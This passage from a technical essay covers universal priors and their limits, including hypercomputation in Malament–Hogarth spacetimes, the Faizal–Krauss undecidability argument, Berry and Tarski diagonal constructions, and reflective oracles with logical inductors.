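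The advantage is tiny, though. M's log loss on a string x of n bits is at most K(x), plus a constant. Someone who knows n can describe x in about as many bits as M's loss on it, so K(x) is at most that loss plus K(n), plus a constant. This second bound also holds when both the prior and the descriptions can use A. Since A hardly shortens descriptions, it can reduce M's loss by at most K(n) bits plus a constant on any n bits of data. For a million bits of data, K(n) is about 30 bits, whereas a halting oracle can reduce the loss by nearly a million.

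On A's own sequence, M's total loss grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. M's total loss after N rounds is at most K(N) plus a constant. Because the total never falls, the same bound holds after any smaller number of rounds. The number 10^(10^100) can be described in a few hundred bits at most, so M loses at most a few hundred bits, plus a constant, over the first 10^(10^100) rounds, which is more rounds than people could ever play.

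### An endless computation in a finite time

General relativity suggests a device that would give much more useful answers. The time a clock records depends on its path through spacetime. In some spacetimes, a computer could run forever by its own clock while an observer on another path waits only a finite time, after which the computer's entire run lies in her past. In *Forever is a Day* (1993), John Earman and John Norton called these Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth.

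*Non-Turing Computers and Non-Turing Computability* (Hogarth 1994) explains how to solve the halting problem in a Malament–Hogarth spacetime. The observer loads a program onto a computer and tells it to send a signal if and only if the program halts. The computer then follows a path that takes infinite time by its own clock. The observer follows another path, which takes finite time by the observer's clock, to a point that light can reach from every stage of the computer's journey. The program halts if a signal has arrived by then, and otherwise it runs forever.

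Hogarth takes a simple example from Earman and Norton: flat spacetime with one point removed, and with distances and durations stretched near the gap. The stretching grows without limit toward the gap, and a path into it lasts forever. The stretching doesn't change where light can travel, so an observer who passes just after the gap can receive light from all of that path.

More elaborate arrangements could answer harder questions, such as whether, for every number n, there are two primes above n that differ by 2. An endless string of Malament–Hogarth regions would provide a separate region to check each n, and any failure would trigger a signal to the observer. Hogarth shows that nesting such strings could settle every statement of arithmetic.

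Some known solutions of Einstein's equations have the required structure, including those for charged and rotating black holes. The computer would stay outside the black hole while the observer fell in, so she could not bring the answer back. In *When Spacetime Lets You Cheat at Logic*, Jaimungal considers these spacetimes not especially exotic. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, lists a rotating black hole among the places where hypercomputation might be possible.

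Malament–Hogarth spacetimes face serious physical objections. Hogarth proved in 1992 that none of them is globally hyperbolic, so the state of the world at one time does not determine everything that happens later. The observer might then receive a false signal that no earlier event explains. If the strong cosmic censorship hypothesis is true, such spacetimes cannot occur in nature. Physicists had not established the hypothesis when Hogarth wrote, and he quoted Earman's view that its prognosis was "not particularly cheerful".

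Earman and Norton also found that in many of these spacetimes, the frequency of the light reaching the observer increases without limit. Suppose the computer sends a pulse every second, and the observer receives them all within an hour, with each interval between arrivals half as long as the one before. The 60th interval lasts about three femtoseconds, so light sent at that stage arrives with roughly 300 trillion times its original frequency. The computer could gradually weaken its signals, but not the stray radiation that arrives with them. That radiation might destroy the observer, or the region she needs to reach.

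The computer also needs unlimited memory. With only 300 bits, it has 2^300 possible states, so after that many steps it has either halted or started repeating itself, and an ordinary computer could in principle determine which. Hogarth replies that Turing's machines also assume unlimited material. But an ordinary program that halts uses only a finite amount of memory, whereas the observer may have to rely on a run that uses an infinite amount to conclude that a program never halts.

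Reliability is an even greater problem for such a conclusion because, as Jaimungal points out, the conclusion rests on the absence of a signal. If the computer has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking down each year, it will almost surely break down eventually. The absence of a signal then shows only that the program didn't halt before the breakdown, which probably came within the first few billion years. An ordinary computer could establish that too, given the same time. The device is a hypercomputer only if its risk of failure shrinks fast enough to give it some chance of running forever.

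Itamar Pitowsky had earlier proposed a version in flat spacetime, where the observer accelerates so strongly that her clock runs slower than the computer's. Slowing it by a factor of 1,000 requires kinetic energy of about 999 times the energy equivalent of her mass, and an unlimited slowdown requires unlimited energy. Aaronson has raised the same energy problem for using such a journey to speed up hard calculations. In Pitowsky's version, the observer also never reaches a moment when the whole computation lies in her past, so she can never conclude from the lack of a signal that the program will run forever.

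### Uncomputable waves and undecidable materials

Uncomputability also appears in ordinary physical theories. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the wave equation in three dimensions can turn a computable initial wave into an uncomputable one.

A spherical wave shows how this can happen. Suppose it starts at rest with height f(r) at distance r from the centre, and waves travel one unit of distance per unit of time. At time t, the height at the centre is f(t) + t × f′(t), where f′ is the slope of f. At time 1 the height is f(1) + f′(1), and f′(1) may be uncomputable even if a program can calculate f to any precision.

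We can build such a function by starting with a flat wave. If program n halts after s steps, we add 2^(−n) to the slope at distance 1 and taper this addition to zero within 1/s on either side. This changes the wave's height by at most 2^(−n)/s. To calculate the height to within a thousandth, we only need to run the programs for 1,000 steps, because all the programs that halt later change it by less than that in total. But the slope at distance 1 is the sum of 2^(−n) over all programs that ever halt, so its nth binary digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't.

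An agent could read these answers only if someone had made the wave with perfect precision. A maker who works to a precision of one thousandth includes only programs that halt within about 1,000 steps, and has already run them. If the unit of distance is a metre, programs that take more than about ten billion steps would need features smaller than an atom. Davis's objection does apply here, because the agent can read only the answers that the maker put in. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong also showed in 2002 that a program can calculate the later wave if it is given the initial slopes as well as the heights.

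The spectral gap of a quantum material is the difference between its lowest energy and the next lowest. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no program can determine, for every such material, whether the gap stays above some fixed positive value as the material grows without limit. They designed interactions between neighbouring particles on a grid that encode the run of a program, so that the answer depends on whether the program halts.

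However, a laboratory sample contains finitely many particles, and a computer can calculate its energies to any precision from a finite table of numbers. The sample reflects only program runs short enough to fit inside it. A larger sample might behave differently, and no computable function of the program's length bounds how large a sample must be to rule this out. An agent would need an infinite sample to read directly whether the program halts.

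Kreinovich (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, similarly distinguishes particular events, which physicists want to predict, from statements about infinitely many cases, which cause the difficulties in logic. A theory can give a computable prediction for every experiment while leaving general questions about its predictions undecidable.

### Does undecidability rule out an algorithmic universe?

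In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw the much stronger conclusion from results like these that no algorithm can capture all of physics, and that the universe therefore cannot be a simulation. Their argument treats a theory of quantum gravity as a finite set of axioms with mechanical rules of inference. If the axioms are consistent and can express arithmetic, Gödel's first theorem implies that some true statements cannot be proved from them. Faizal and colleagues propose adding a "truth predicate" that certifies true statements by non-algorithmic means, and they cite undecidable properties such as the spectral gap as evidence that such a predicate operates in nature.

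One of Faizal and colleagues' premises is false as stated. Chaitin proved that a theory of this kind cannot prove that any particular string has a description length above a certain limit. They claim instead that the theory cannot decide any sentence whose own description length exceeds the limit. But the theory can easily prove that x = x, even when x is a random number so long that the sentence's description length exceeds the limit.

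The central inference also fails, as Redden argues in *Provability vs. Execution* (2025). Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that a program updates by a few fixed rules. The program can always calculate the next step, even though no program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. A simulation of a universe would only need to carry out the steps. Faizal and colleagues would have to show that some physical process can't proceed without the answer to an undecidable question.

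M would have no special difficulty predicting such a universe. A short program can generate the successive states of a Game of Life, so M's forecasts converge on the right ones, even though some questions about the game's distant future are undecidable.

Redden replies that nobody has shown any hypercomputer to be physically possible "due to the Church-Turing thesis", but the dispute is about whether the physical form of that thesis is true. The Game of Life example shows only that a computable universe can contain undecidable problems.

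*Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) gives another quantum example of the difference between proof and calculation. A system is frustration-free if one state minimises the energy of every local interaction at once. A problem is decidable if some program answers every case correctly. As the title indicates, such a program can exist even when a given set of axioms cannot prove an answer.

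Other responses focus on the appeal to non-algorithmic understanding. In *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, Khan (2026) considers the argument an important contribution but asks for clarification, so that this understanding doesn't appear to be a special human ability. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (May 2026) accepts the undecidability results but argues that an ultimate description based on such understanding would no longer be physics. Faizal and colleagues also don't describe how anyone could put a question to the truth predicate and read the answer, even if it existed.

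*Gödel's Undecidability Theorems and the Search for a Theory of Everything* (Kiefer, 2024) concludes more cautiously that unless spacetime is fundamentally discrete, we can never decide whether a given theory is the final one. That would limit what physicists can know about their theories, but it would not make any process in nature uncomputable.

### The dispute over hypercomputers

Davis argued that the success of ordinary computers makes it very plausible that the standard theory has correctly identified what computation is, and extremely doubtful that there is any more general form. *Turing's Titanic Machine?* also quotes the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who denies that there is any serious debate. Quantum computers give their view some support. They may be much faster than ordinary computers at some tasks, but under the standard model of quantum computing they can compute nothing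 that an ordinary program cannot.

The philosopher Jack Copeland replies that people misread the original thesis. On his account, Turing and Alonzo Church were describing what a human clerk could calculate by following rules with pencil and paper, so their evidence has little bearing on what other physical systems can do. Hogarth adds that the agreement between the many definitions of computability, which people often cite in the thesis's favour, is weak evidence here. Those definitions all assume that nobody can complete infinitely many steps, so they all fail if that assumption is wrong.

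Copeland and Hogarth are right that we cannot tell from logic alone what physics permits, but that is no reason to expect a hypercomputer. The designs that would provide halting answers all depend on some unlimited quantity, such as precision, memory or energy.

The informal post *Can somebody explain this to me?* observes that critics mostly attack particular designs, and asks whether a general argument exists. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) discusses one candidate, David Deutsch's principle that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. The principle would exclude hypercomputers, but Deutsch proposed it as a principle of physics and did not derive it from logic. The paper also argues that people can't obtain the equations and starting conditions for systems as complex as the brain. That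 would hinder human modellers but not M, which already includes every computable model.

Robin Gandy proved in 1980 that a deterministic machine can compute only what ordinary programs can if it works in discrete steps, its parts have a minimum size, and influences within it have a maximum speed. A computer in a Malament–Hogarth spacetime could meet these conditions at every step and still give an observer a result that no ordinary program could compute, but only because the observer receives the outcome of infinitely many steps.

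## Stronger priors and why none covers everything

An agent could avoid having to replace its prior by starting with one that is stronger than M and already gives some weight to the hypothesis that a black box always answers correctly. Several such priors exist, but most are harder to compute than M, and each fails to predict some sequences that a slightly stronger prior would predict.

### Priors stronger than M

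Let H be a halting oracle, and let M^H be the relative universal prior, whose hypotheses are programs that can consult H. A quantity is limit computable if a program can output approximations that converge to it. Hutter proves that these are exactly the quantities a program with H can compute to any precision. M^H therefore dominates every limit computable prior.

A program with access to H can do the calculation by going through the guesses in order and using H to check whether a search for a later guess that differs by more than the permitted error would ever halt. The first guess for which the search would never halt is close enough. Conversely, an ordinary program can imitate H by running other programs and treating each one as non-halting until it halts. A single calculation uses H only finitely many times, so all the provisional answers it relies on eventually become correct.

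M^H is not limit computable, because it dominates every limit computable prior, and Hutter proved that no limit computable prior does. An agent with H can approximate M^H from below, much as an ordinary program approximates M. To calculate M^H to any desired precision, the agent needs a stronger oracle, H′, which answers halting questions about programs that consult H.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber went beyond M without oracles by letting machines correct their output, which the machine that defines M cannot do. He calls a sequence describable if some finite program, running forever, prints it and revises each bit only finitely many times. One example is the history of a universe whose apparent noise is 1 at step n if program n halts and 0 otherwise. A machine can write a 0 for every program, run them all in parallel and change a 0 to a 1 when its program halts,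 so every bit eventually settles. By Hutter's result, the describable sequences are exactly those that a program with H can compute.

We can feed coin flips to this kind of machine and ask how likely its output is to settle on something beginning with x. But some programs flip a bit back and forth forever, and Schmidhuber proved that no program can identify them, even if its guesses only have to be right eventually. If some program's guesses always settled on the right answer, we could write a second program that runs the first to get guesses about its own behavior. The second program would keep its output fixed while the current guess is "never settles" and keep flipping a bit while the guess is "settles", so the final guess would be wrong.

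Demski noted in the 2009 thread that Schmidhuber's prior is therefore not even limit computable, unlike M. He suggested that an agent could still approximate part of it by using a theorem prover to show that as many programs as possible settle.

Schmidhuber also defined a more manageable prior. Its machines may revise their output only if the new string comes later in alphabetical order, with 0 before 1. They can still produce the halting answers in the limit, where the only changes are from 0 to 1, and Ω, where the running total only rises. Their output always settles. The prior dominates M and, unlike M, loses at most a constant on the digits of Ω.

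Each of its probabilities is the difference between two numbers that an ordinary program can approximate from below, so its forecasts are limit computable, like M's. But M^H is stronger still. Schmidhuber showed that for any n, some string needs about n bits on the restricted machine but only about log n bits on one that can revise its output freely.

He also pointed out that the objects these priors favour over M are precisely those that take an immense time to compute. He thought a prior that favours fast programs might be the most plausible one for our universe.

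In 2005, Dai proposed a much stronger prior that uses definitions in the language of set theory instead of programs. If the language has n symbols, each definition of length l adds n^(−l) to the weight of the object it defines. With 16 symbols, for example, a 50-symbol definition adds 2^(−200). As with programs, no definition may be the beginning of another, or the total weight could be infinite. This prior gives weight to the answers of H, H′ and every other oracle that set theory can define.

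None of those oracles is enough to compute the prior. If one were, set theory could define the prior, and therefore also a sequence that always takes the bit with the lower probability under that prior. That sequence would have a positive weight because it has a definition, but the probability of its first n bits would shrink to zero as n grows.

A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked what the prior should do with the definition "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". This hypothesis concerns the sizes of infinite sets, and the standard axioms neither prove nor refute it. Dai answered that the weight should go to whichever number is correct under the standard interpretation of second-order set theory, even if no known method of proof can determine which. The prior therefore assumes that such questions have answers. Dai compared this to whether P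 equals NP, which might also be unprovable either way, even though agents must make decisions that depend on it.

### Why the climb does not end

Putnam's argument against computable forecasters used a sequence that always takes the bit the forecaster considers less likely. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg asks whether one could escape this argument by finding a class of forecasters that contains its own universal member.

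Suppose f(i, x) gave the value at x of the i-th function on a list of all functions computed by programs that always halt. If f were computable, g(x) = f(x, x) + 1 would be too, so g would have to be on the list. But g differs from every function on the list, so f can't be computable. If we allow programs that run forever, the contradiction disappears, because f(i, i) may have no value, and then g(i) has none either. This is why a universal machine can exist. Similarly, M can belong to the class it dominates because its hypotheses are programs that may stop printing.

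But forecasts are ratios of M's probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows that the contradiction returns for them. Suppose a program could approximate M's forecasts from below. We could then write a second program that prints 1s until the approximation shows that M gives the next 1 a probability above one half, then prints a 0 and starts again. M learns every computable sequence, including one that continues with 1s forever, so the second program would always reach its next 0. Its output would be a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which M had given a probability below one half. M would then fail to learn that sequence, which contradicts the fact that it learns every computable one.

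In general, a class of forecasters has no universal member if, for each forecaster in the class, another member correctly predicts the sequence built against it. Limit computable forecasters are such a class. A program with H can calculate any limit computable forecaster's forecasts closely enough to choose, in every round, a bit to which that forecaster gives a probability below 0.51. The forecaster never learns to predict the resulting sequence, but another limit computable forecaster gets every bit right.

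M^H learns that sequence too. But a program with H′ can compute M^H's forecasts and, in the same way, build a sequence that M^H predicts badly. After a million rounds, M^H has lost more than 971,000 bits, while the prior with H′ has lost at most the length of the program that builds the sequence, plus a constant. The prior with H′ fails on a sequence that requires the next oracle, H′′, to compute, and Sterkenburg notes that the argument works at every level of this hierarchy. The argument assumes that each oracle's answers are fixed, so oracles that sometimes answer at random can avoid it.

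The missed sequences don't have to be complicated. Legg shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that for every computable predictor that names the next bit, some computable sequence makes it wrong every time, and that sequence's description is at most a constant longer than the predictor's. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a description of up to 1,000 bits must therefore be at least about 1,000 bits long. The same reasoning applies to predictors that use oracles. M^H has a short definition, so a short program with H′ can print a sequence that defeats it.

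An agent could combine the whole hierarchy in one prior by giving half its weight to M, a quarter to M^H, an eighth to the prior with H′ and so on. Hutter points out that for any list of priors, even an infinite one, some mixture dominates them all. But since we can define this mixture, we can also define a sequence it predicts badly, and a stronger prior could include that sequence. Similarly, we can always improve a limit computable prior by mixing it equally with one it doesn't dominate. Hutter concludes that there is no largest set of priors that a limit computable prior can dominate.

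No prior gives positive probability to every infinite sequence. At most ten sequences can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more, and so on. We could therefore list all the sequences with positive probability, but no list, even an infinite one, can contain every infinite sequence. Most of the omitted sequences have no finite description, and Schmidhuber is willing to assume that our universe isn't one of them. The sequences built against particular priors are more troubling because they have finite descriptions.

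None of this shows that hypercomputers are impossible. As Ord and Kieu argue in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute the function constructed to differ from every function that machines of that type compute. H can answer every halting question about ordinary programs without contradiction because it isn't an ordinary program.

Putnam thought scientists avoid the problem by using the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually adopt and keep it. Sterkenburg replies that Bayesian methods are in the same position. If a program supplies the proposals, the whole method is computable, so Putnam's construction defeats it. If the proposals come from somewhere else, a Bayesian can also add them to a mixture.

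### Berry's paradox as a construction

Dai reaches the same limit with a different argument, based on Berry's paradox. The paradox concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words". That phrase seems to define the number in only twelve words.

Let P be any prior over the positive integers, and let x be the smallest integer whose probability under P is below some tiny threshold (Dai used the reciprocal of a number far too large to write out). That description of x is short, so a prior that favours everything with a short description should give x a reasonable probability. P gives x a probability below the threshold, so P isn't such a prior.

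For a smaller example, let P(n) = 1/(n(n + 1)). The probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they sum to one. If the threshold is one in a million, x is 1,000, because P(999) = 1/999,000 is above the threshold and P(1,000) = 1/1,001,000 is below it.

One low probability proves little, since a prior can dominate another and still assign probabilities that are lower by any fixed factor. Demski asked whether the paradox depends on the assumption that only description length matters. Dai replied with a version that uses only dominance and constructs a prior P′ that P doesn't dominate.

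This construction works with modest thresholds. For each k, let x_k be the smallest integer whose probability under P is below 4^(−k). One always exists because at most 4^k integers can have a probability of 4^(−k) or more. Let P′ give half its weight to P and divide the other half among these integers, with x_k getting a fraction 2^(−k) of that half. If two of the integers coincide, their shares add. In the example, x_k is 2^k.

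| k | x_k | Probability under P | Probability under P′ | P′ divided by P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 1,056 | 1 in 62 | 17 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,049,600 | 1 in 2,046 | 513 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 2.1 million | 524,289 |

The ratio in the last column grows without limit, so P does not dominate P′, while P′ gives every integer at least half the probability that P gives it. The same construction works for any P, including P′ itself.

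Hutter used a similar construction to prove that no computable prior dominates all computable priors. Given a computable prior P, he divided the integers into blocks that double in size, picked the integer in each block that P considers least likely, and built a new prior that favors these integers. The twentieth block has 524,288 members, so P gives its least likely integer a probability of at most 1 in 524,288, while the new prior gives it 1 in 420. With a halting oracle, the same proof shows that no limit computable prior dominates all limit computable priors. Dai's paradox therefore contains a sound proof about dominance, even if one rejects the claim that x deserves a higher probability.

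Demski first thought that x was ill-defined because it would refer to every level of Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages, in which each language can define truth for the one below. Dai answered that for any particular well-defined P, x is at most one level above P. The difficulty with levels arises only for claims about all well-defined priors together. Demski agreed that this still leaves an easy way to refute any particular candidate for a universal prior. He expected that a solution to the standard paradoxes of truth would also apply to this one.

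### A device that decides truth

Tarski also proved that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

Dai applied this theorem to his set-theoretic prior. Suppose a device correctly reports whether any sentence of set theory is true. The language of set theory cannot define the device's complete list of answers, so the prior gives zero probability to the device always being right. Dai considered such a device very unlikely but not impossible. Adding a word for truth to the language wouldn't solve the problem, because the richer language couldn't define its own truth either. The story of the alien box raised the same problem for M, much lower in the hierarchy.

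*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves a related result about priors that assign probabilities to sentences. A prior that gives probability one to every truth of arithmetic is not definable in the language of arithmetic. Such a prior gives every arithmetical falsehood probability zero, so if it were definable, "has probability one" would define arithmetical truth in that language, which is impossible.

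The idea that a richer language makes the prior less accessible is credited to Putnam. Requiring certainty only about what the axioms prove lets arithmetic define some of the priors, but the ones found are still not computable.

A prior built from arithmetical definitions gives zero probability to the infinite list of answers from a device that decides arithmetical truth, but it can still forecast finite parts of the list well, as M can with the halting box. Mercier and colleagues note that arithmetic can define truth for all sentences with up to any fixed number of alternations between "for every" and "there is". A definition roughly as long as the longest question so far is therefore enough to predict every answer up to that point. So the prior's total loss grows at most roughly in proportion to that length, while the number of possible questions grows exponentially with it.

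### Is a missing hypothesis a real loss?

One reply to the Berry argument is that x has no description in the relevant sense, because no program could use the phrase to find x. Dai conceded that the phrase is not a description under Solomonoff induction, but asked how we could rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device to find x and show it to us. Another commenter objected that a description of x has to include a description of P, which may be long. This objection has some force against a single x, but not against the construction of P′, which requires describing P only once while the shortfall grows without limit.

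Others on the same page proposed treating an uncomputable sequence as random, as M in effect does with the sequence built against it. One commenter could not see what a more useful solution would look like. Treating the sequence as random is a good answer for an agent without a hypercomputer, because no computable forecaster can do much better. But if a device can generate the sequence, an agent that treats the bits as random loses nearly one bit per round. Even then, the agent may not need a stronger prior, because normalised M can learn to copy the device's output if it sees each bit before it has to predict it.

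Yudkowsky doubted that Tarski's theorem reveals a fault in induction. He thought the contradiction arises as soon as a language can express arbitrary claims about everything, including its own sentences, because it can then state a version of the liar paradox. The contradiction appears even if no agent assigns that sentence a probability.

A similar reply was that the truth-telling device is impossible, because someone could ask it whether it will answer "no" to that very question. Dai answered that his device judges only sentences of a particular logic, which may be much simpler than the universe containing the device. The device would then not have to answer the paradoxical question.

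The discussion turned to a device that accepts a sentence if it holds in every set that could serve as a small universe of sets. Dai wanted a device that tests sentences against the full universe instead, and gave "these axioms of set theory do not all hold" as a sentence on which the two would differ. If no set is large enough to satisfy the axioms, the sentence is true within every set but false in the full universe. The reply was that some universes do contain sets that satisfy the axioms, so the right answer depends on which universe the device refers to. This partly supports Yudkowsky's view, because saying that a device "decides truth" is incomplete until we specify the language and its interpretation. Even after we specify them, Dai's question about the device's probability needs an answer.

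In *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* (2007), Demski defended uncomputable models on other grounds. He argued that mathematicians and physicists regularly use concepts they can define but not compute, such as the set of all numbers that programs under 100 kilobytes can print. He also found it ironic that theories like Solomonoff's are uncomputable themselves but restrict an agent to computable models. Such an agent could not understand the principle behind its own design, while one that reasoned in formal logic could.

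*The Importance of Uncomputable Models* (2009) extends the argument to everyday objects. Demski described bubbles, planets and grasshoppers as patterns that return to a stable state after small disturbances. Whether a process will converge in this way can be even harder to determine than whether a program halts, but people reason about stable objects all the time. He admitted that his argument is weakest at the step from convergence in general to convergence fast enough to matter, which a program can check. He still thought that the abstract question often takes less work to reason about than the many questions about particular times that it summarizes.

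Demski acknowledged in the 2009 thread that these models cannot give a computable reasoner more than a constant advantage over M in log loss. His case is therefore about what an agent can understand and how conveniently it can reason, which M's guarantee does not cover.

Dai wanted a method of induction that, for any formal language, gives nonzero probability to a device that decides truth in that language, or, failing that, a principled reason to give such devices zero. Yudkowsky replied that once we specify which languages count as "any formal language", none of them can define truth for all of them together. We can partly satisfy Dai's request using Hutter's result on mixtures, which gives, for any list of languages with definite interpretations, a prior with positive weight on a truth-deciding device for each one. But if a language on the list can define that prior, it can also define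 a sequence that the prior never learns.

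## Reflective oracles and logical inductors

A prior built on a fixed oracle makes forecasts that the oracle alone cannot compute, which allows some sequence to defeat the prior. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described an oracle that answers some questions at random. Programs that consult it can forecast one another, and one of the resulting forecasters dominates all the others. Logical inductors, which appeared a year later, yield a prior stronger than M from an ordinary program that sets prices for mathematical claims. Both constructions can be limit computable.

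### Questions about machines that use the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to model players who know each other's programs. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If each player runs the other's program to predict its move, both programs run forever. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it answers questions only about programs that don't use the oracle, and both players' programs would use it.

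A query to a reflective oracle specifies a machine and a threshold p. The machine may flip coins and query the same oracle. The oracle answers 1 if the machine's probability of outputting 1 is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any bias.

Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above one half, the oracle would always answer 1, so the machine would never output 1. If 1 − a were below one half, the oracle would always answer 0, so the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so a must be one half, and the machine behaves like a fair coin. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the oracle has to answer 1 with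 probability 0.7.

A more elaborate machine might repeat the same query a thousand times to estimate the oracle's bias before choosing its output, but that doesn't produce a contradiction either. A thousand answers can't determine the bias exactly, so a small change in the bias changes the machine's behaviour only slightly, and some bias is always consistent with the result. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that one set of answer probabilities can satisfy every query at once.

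If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.6, 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns it a definite probability of outputting 1, somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Another program can find that number to any precision by repeatedly halving the range. With the oracle, every machine therefore defines a forecast whose two probabilities add to one.

These answers don't reveal whether the machine stops. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, and that no program can solve the halting problem by consulting it. Such a program could also calculate, to any precision, the oracle's answer about the program's own output. It could then reliably do the opposite, which is impossible.

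### A class that contains its own best predictor

Each machine that consults the oracle gives one hypothesis, with the oracle filling in any lost probability. As with M, we can mix these hypotheses, giving each a weight of about 2^(−K). A program with the oracle can approximate this mixture from below, and Leike and colleagues showed how to turn the mixture into another machine that consults the oracle. The oracle fills in that machine's lost probability too, and the resulting predictor belongs to the class and dominates every hypothesis in it.

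The reflective predictor also dominates M. A program can approximate M from below, so the same construction gives a hypothesis in the class whose probabilities are never lower than M's.

To try to defeat the reflective predictor, we can build a machine that queries the oracle before each bit on whether the predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. This machine is one of the predictor's hypotheses. Suppose its description length and the constant come to 100 bits. Whenever the forecast differs from one half, the machine's output is certain and the predictor loses more than one bit on it. By dominance, we can expect at most 100 such rounds in the infinite game. In the other rounds, the forecast is exactly one half, and the oracle's answers approach fair coin flips. The machine's output is therefore close to random noise, which no forecaster with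 this oracle can predict much better than the reflective predictor does.

An outsider with a halting oracle H can still defeat the predictor. If the reflective oracle is limit computable, the outsider can use H to closely approximate the predictor's forecasts and, in every round, choose a bit to which the predictor assigns probability below 0.51. The reflective oracle's random answers don't prevent this, because the outsider doesn't need to query it. On the resulting sequence, the predictor's loss exceeds that of M^H, the universal prior relative to H, by an amount that grows without limit.

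With this oracle, the reflective predictor also gives zero probability to a black box answering every halting question correctly forever, for much the same reason as M. If it gave the infinite list of correct answers a positive probability, then beyond some point it would always give the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong one. A program could then solve the halting problem by querying the oracle to find the more likely answer, which Leike and colleagues ruled out.

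### Comparing the predictor with edited versions of itself

Kusum derives several guarantees for the reflective predictor from a single argument. Suppose a program edits the predictor's forecasts. A program with access to the oracle can compute the original forecasts and therefore the edited ones, so the edited forecasts are another hypothesis in the class. On every sequence, the predictor's total loss therefore exceeds that of the edited version by at most the length of the editing program plus a constant, so no short edit can keep improving the forecasts forever.

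This provides the comparison for selected bits that M's guarantee may not cover. The edited version assigns probability 1 to a rule's prediction wherever the rule makes one, and keeps the original forecast elsewhere. If the rule is always right, and the editing program and constant together come to 50 bits, the predictor's total log loss on the selected bits is at most 50 bits. The probabilities it gives to the wrong values of those bits then sum to at most 50 ln 2, or about 35. For normalised M, no constant bounds this sum.

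Kusum states this result for rules that respond to every history. The argument also works for the rule that derives halting answers from the digits of Ω, although that rule runs forever if the digits are false. The oracle then fills in the missing forecasts. These forecasts don't matter because the actual sequence never contains false digits.

The main theorem covers partly specified models. Each model is a program that gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1 after each history. For example, it might set limits of 0.6 and 0.8 after a dark sky and no limits after a clear one. The model allows any source that stays within its limits, even if no program can generate the source's bits.

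Here the edited version moves each forecast that falls outside the limits to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the predictor gives a 1 a probability of 0.5 after a dark sky. The edited version gives it 0.6. If the true probability is 0.7, the change reduces the expected loss by 0.088 bits, and even if it is 0.6, the change saves 0.029 bits. In general, moving a forecast by a distance d saves at least 2d² / ln 2 bits on average. The total saving can't exceed the length of the editing program plus a constant, so Kusum obtains

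expected sum of d² ≤ ½ ln 2 × (K(model) + a constant).

If the last factor is 100 bits, the predictor's forecasts should be more than 0.1 outside the limits in at most about 3,470 rounds of an infinite game. The bound has the same form as the one in Solomonoff's convergence theorem, but depends on the description length of the limits rather than that of the whole source. Kusum also proves a version for events involving the next m bits, such as at least three 1s in the next ten, with a bound roughly m times as large.

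A probabilistic rule is the special case in which the two limits are equal. For the device that gives the right answer 90% of the time, both limits for the correct answer are 0.9, and the other bits are unrestricted. The reflective predictor's forecasts for the correct answer then approach 0.9 with probability one, however an adversary chooses the other bits. Whether the same is true of normalised M is still an open problem.

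Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. For example, when a calibrated predictor keeps giving probabilities near 0.7, about 70% of those bits are 1s. If only 60% were 1s, an edited version of the predictor that changed 0.7 to 0.6 would gain about 0.033 bits per forecast. If its advantage over the original were limited to 100 bits, it would reach that limit after about 3,100 forecasts, so the mismatch can't last. In the formal version, forecasts near the ends of the chosen range count for less, because a program can't always tell whether a forecast falls exactly on a boundary.

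The statistician A. P. Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian agent's prior assigns probability one to the agent being calibrated. But the agent may not be calibrated if its prior leaves out the truth. Kusum's result holds without this exception, even on the sequence that the outsider with H builds. Calibration is a weak requirement, though, since a forecaster that always gives a probability of one half is calibrated on any sequence with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, however predictable the sequence is.

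### Agents that have to predict each other

M's computable hypotheses don't include another agent that uses M, because that agent's behaviour is uncomputable. The corresponding problem in game theory, called the grain of truth problem, is to find a class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues describe a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. If we add tit-for-tat to the class, the best response may lie outside it.

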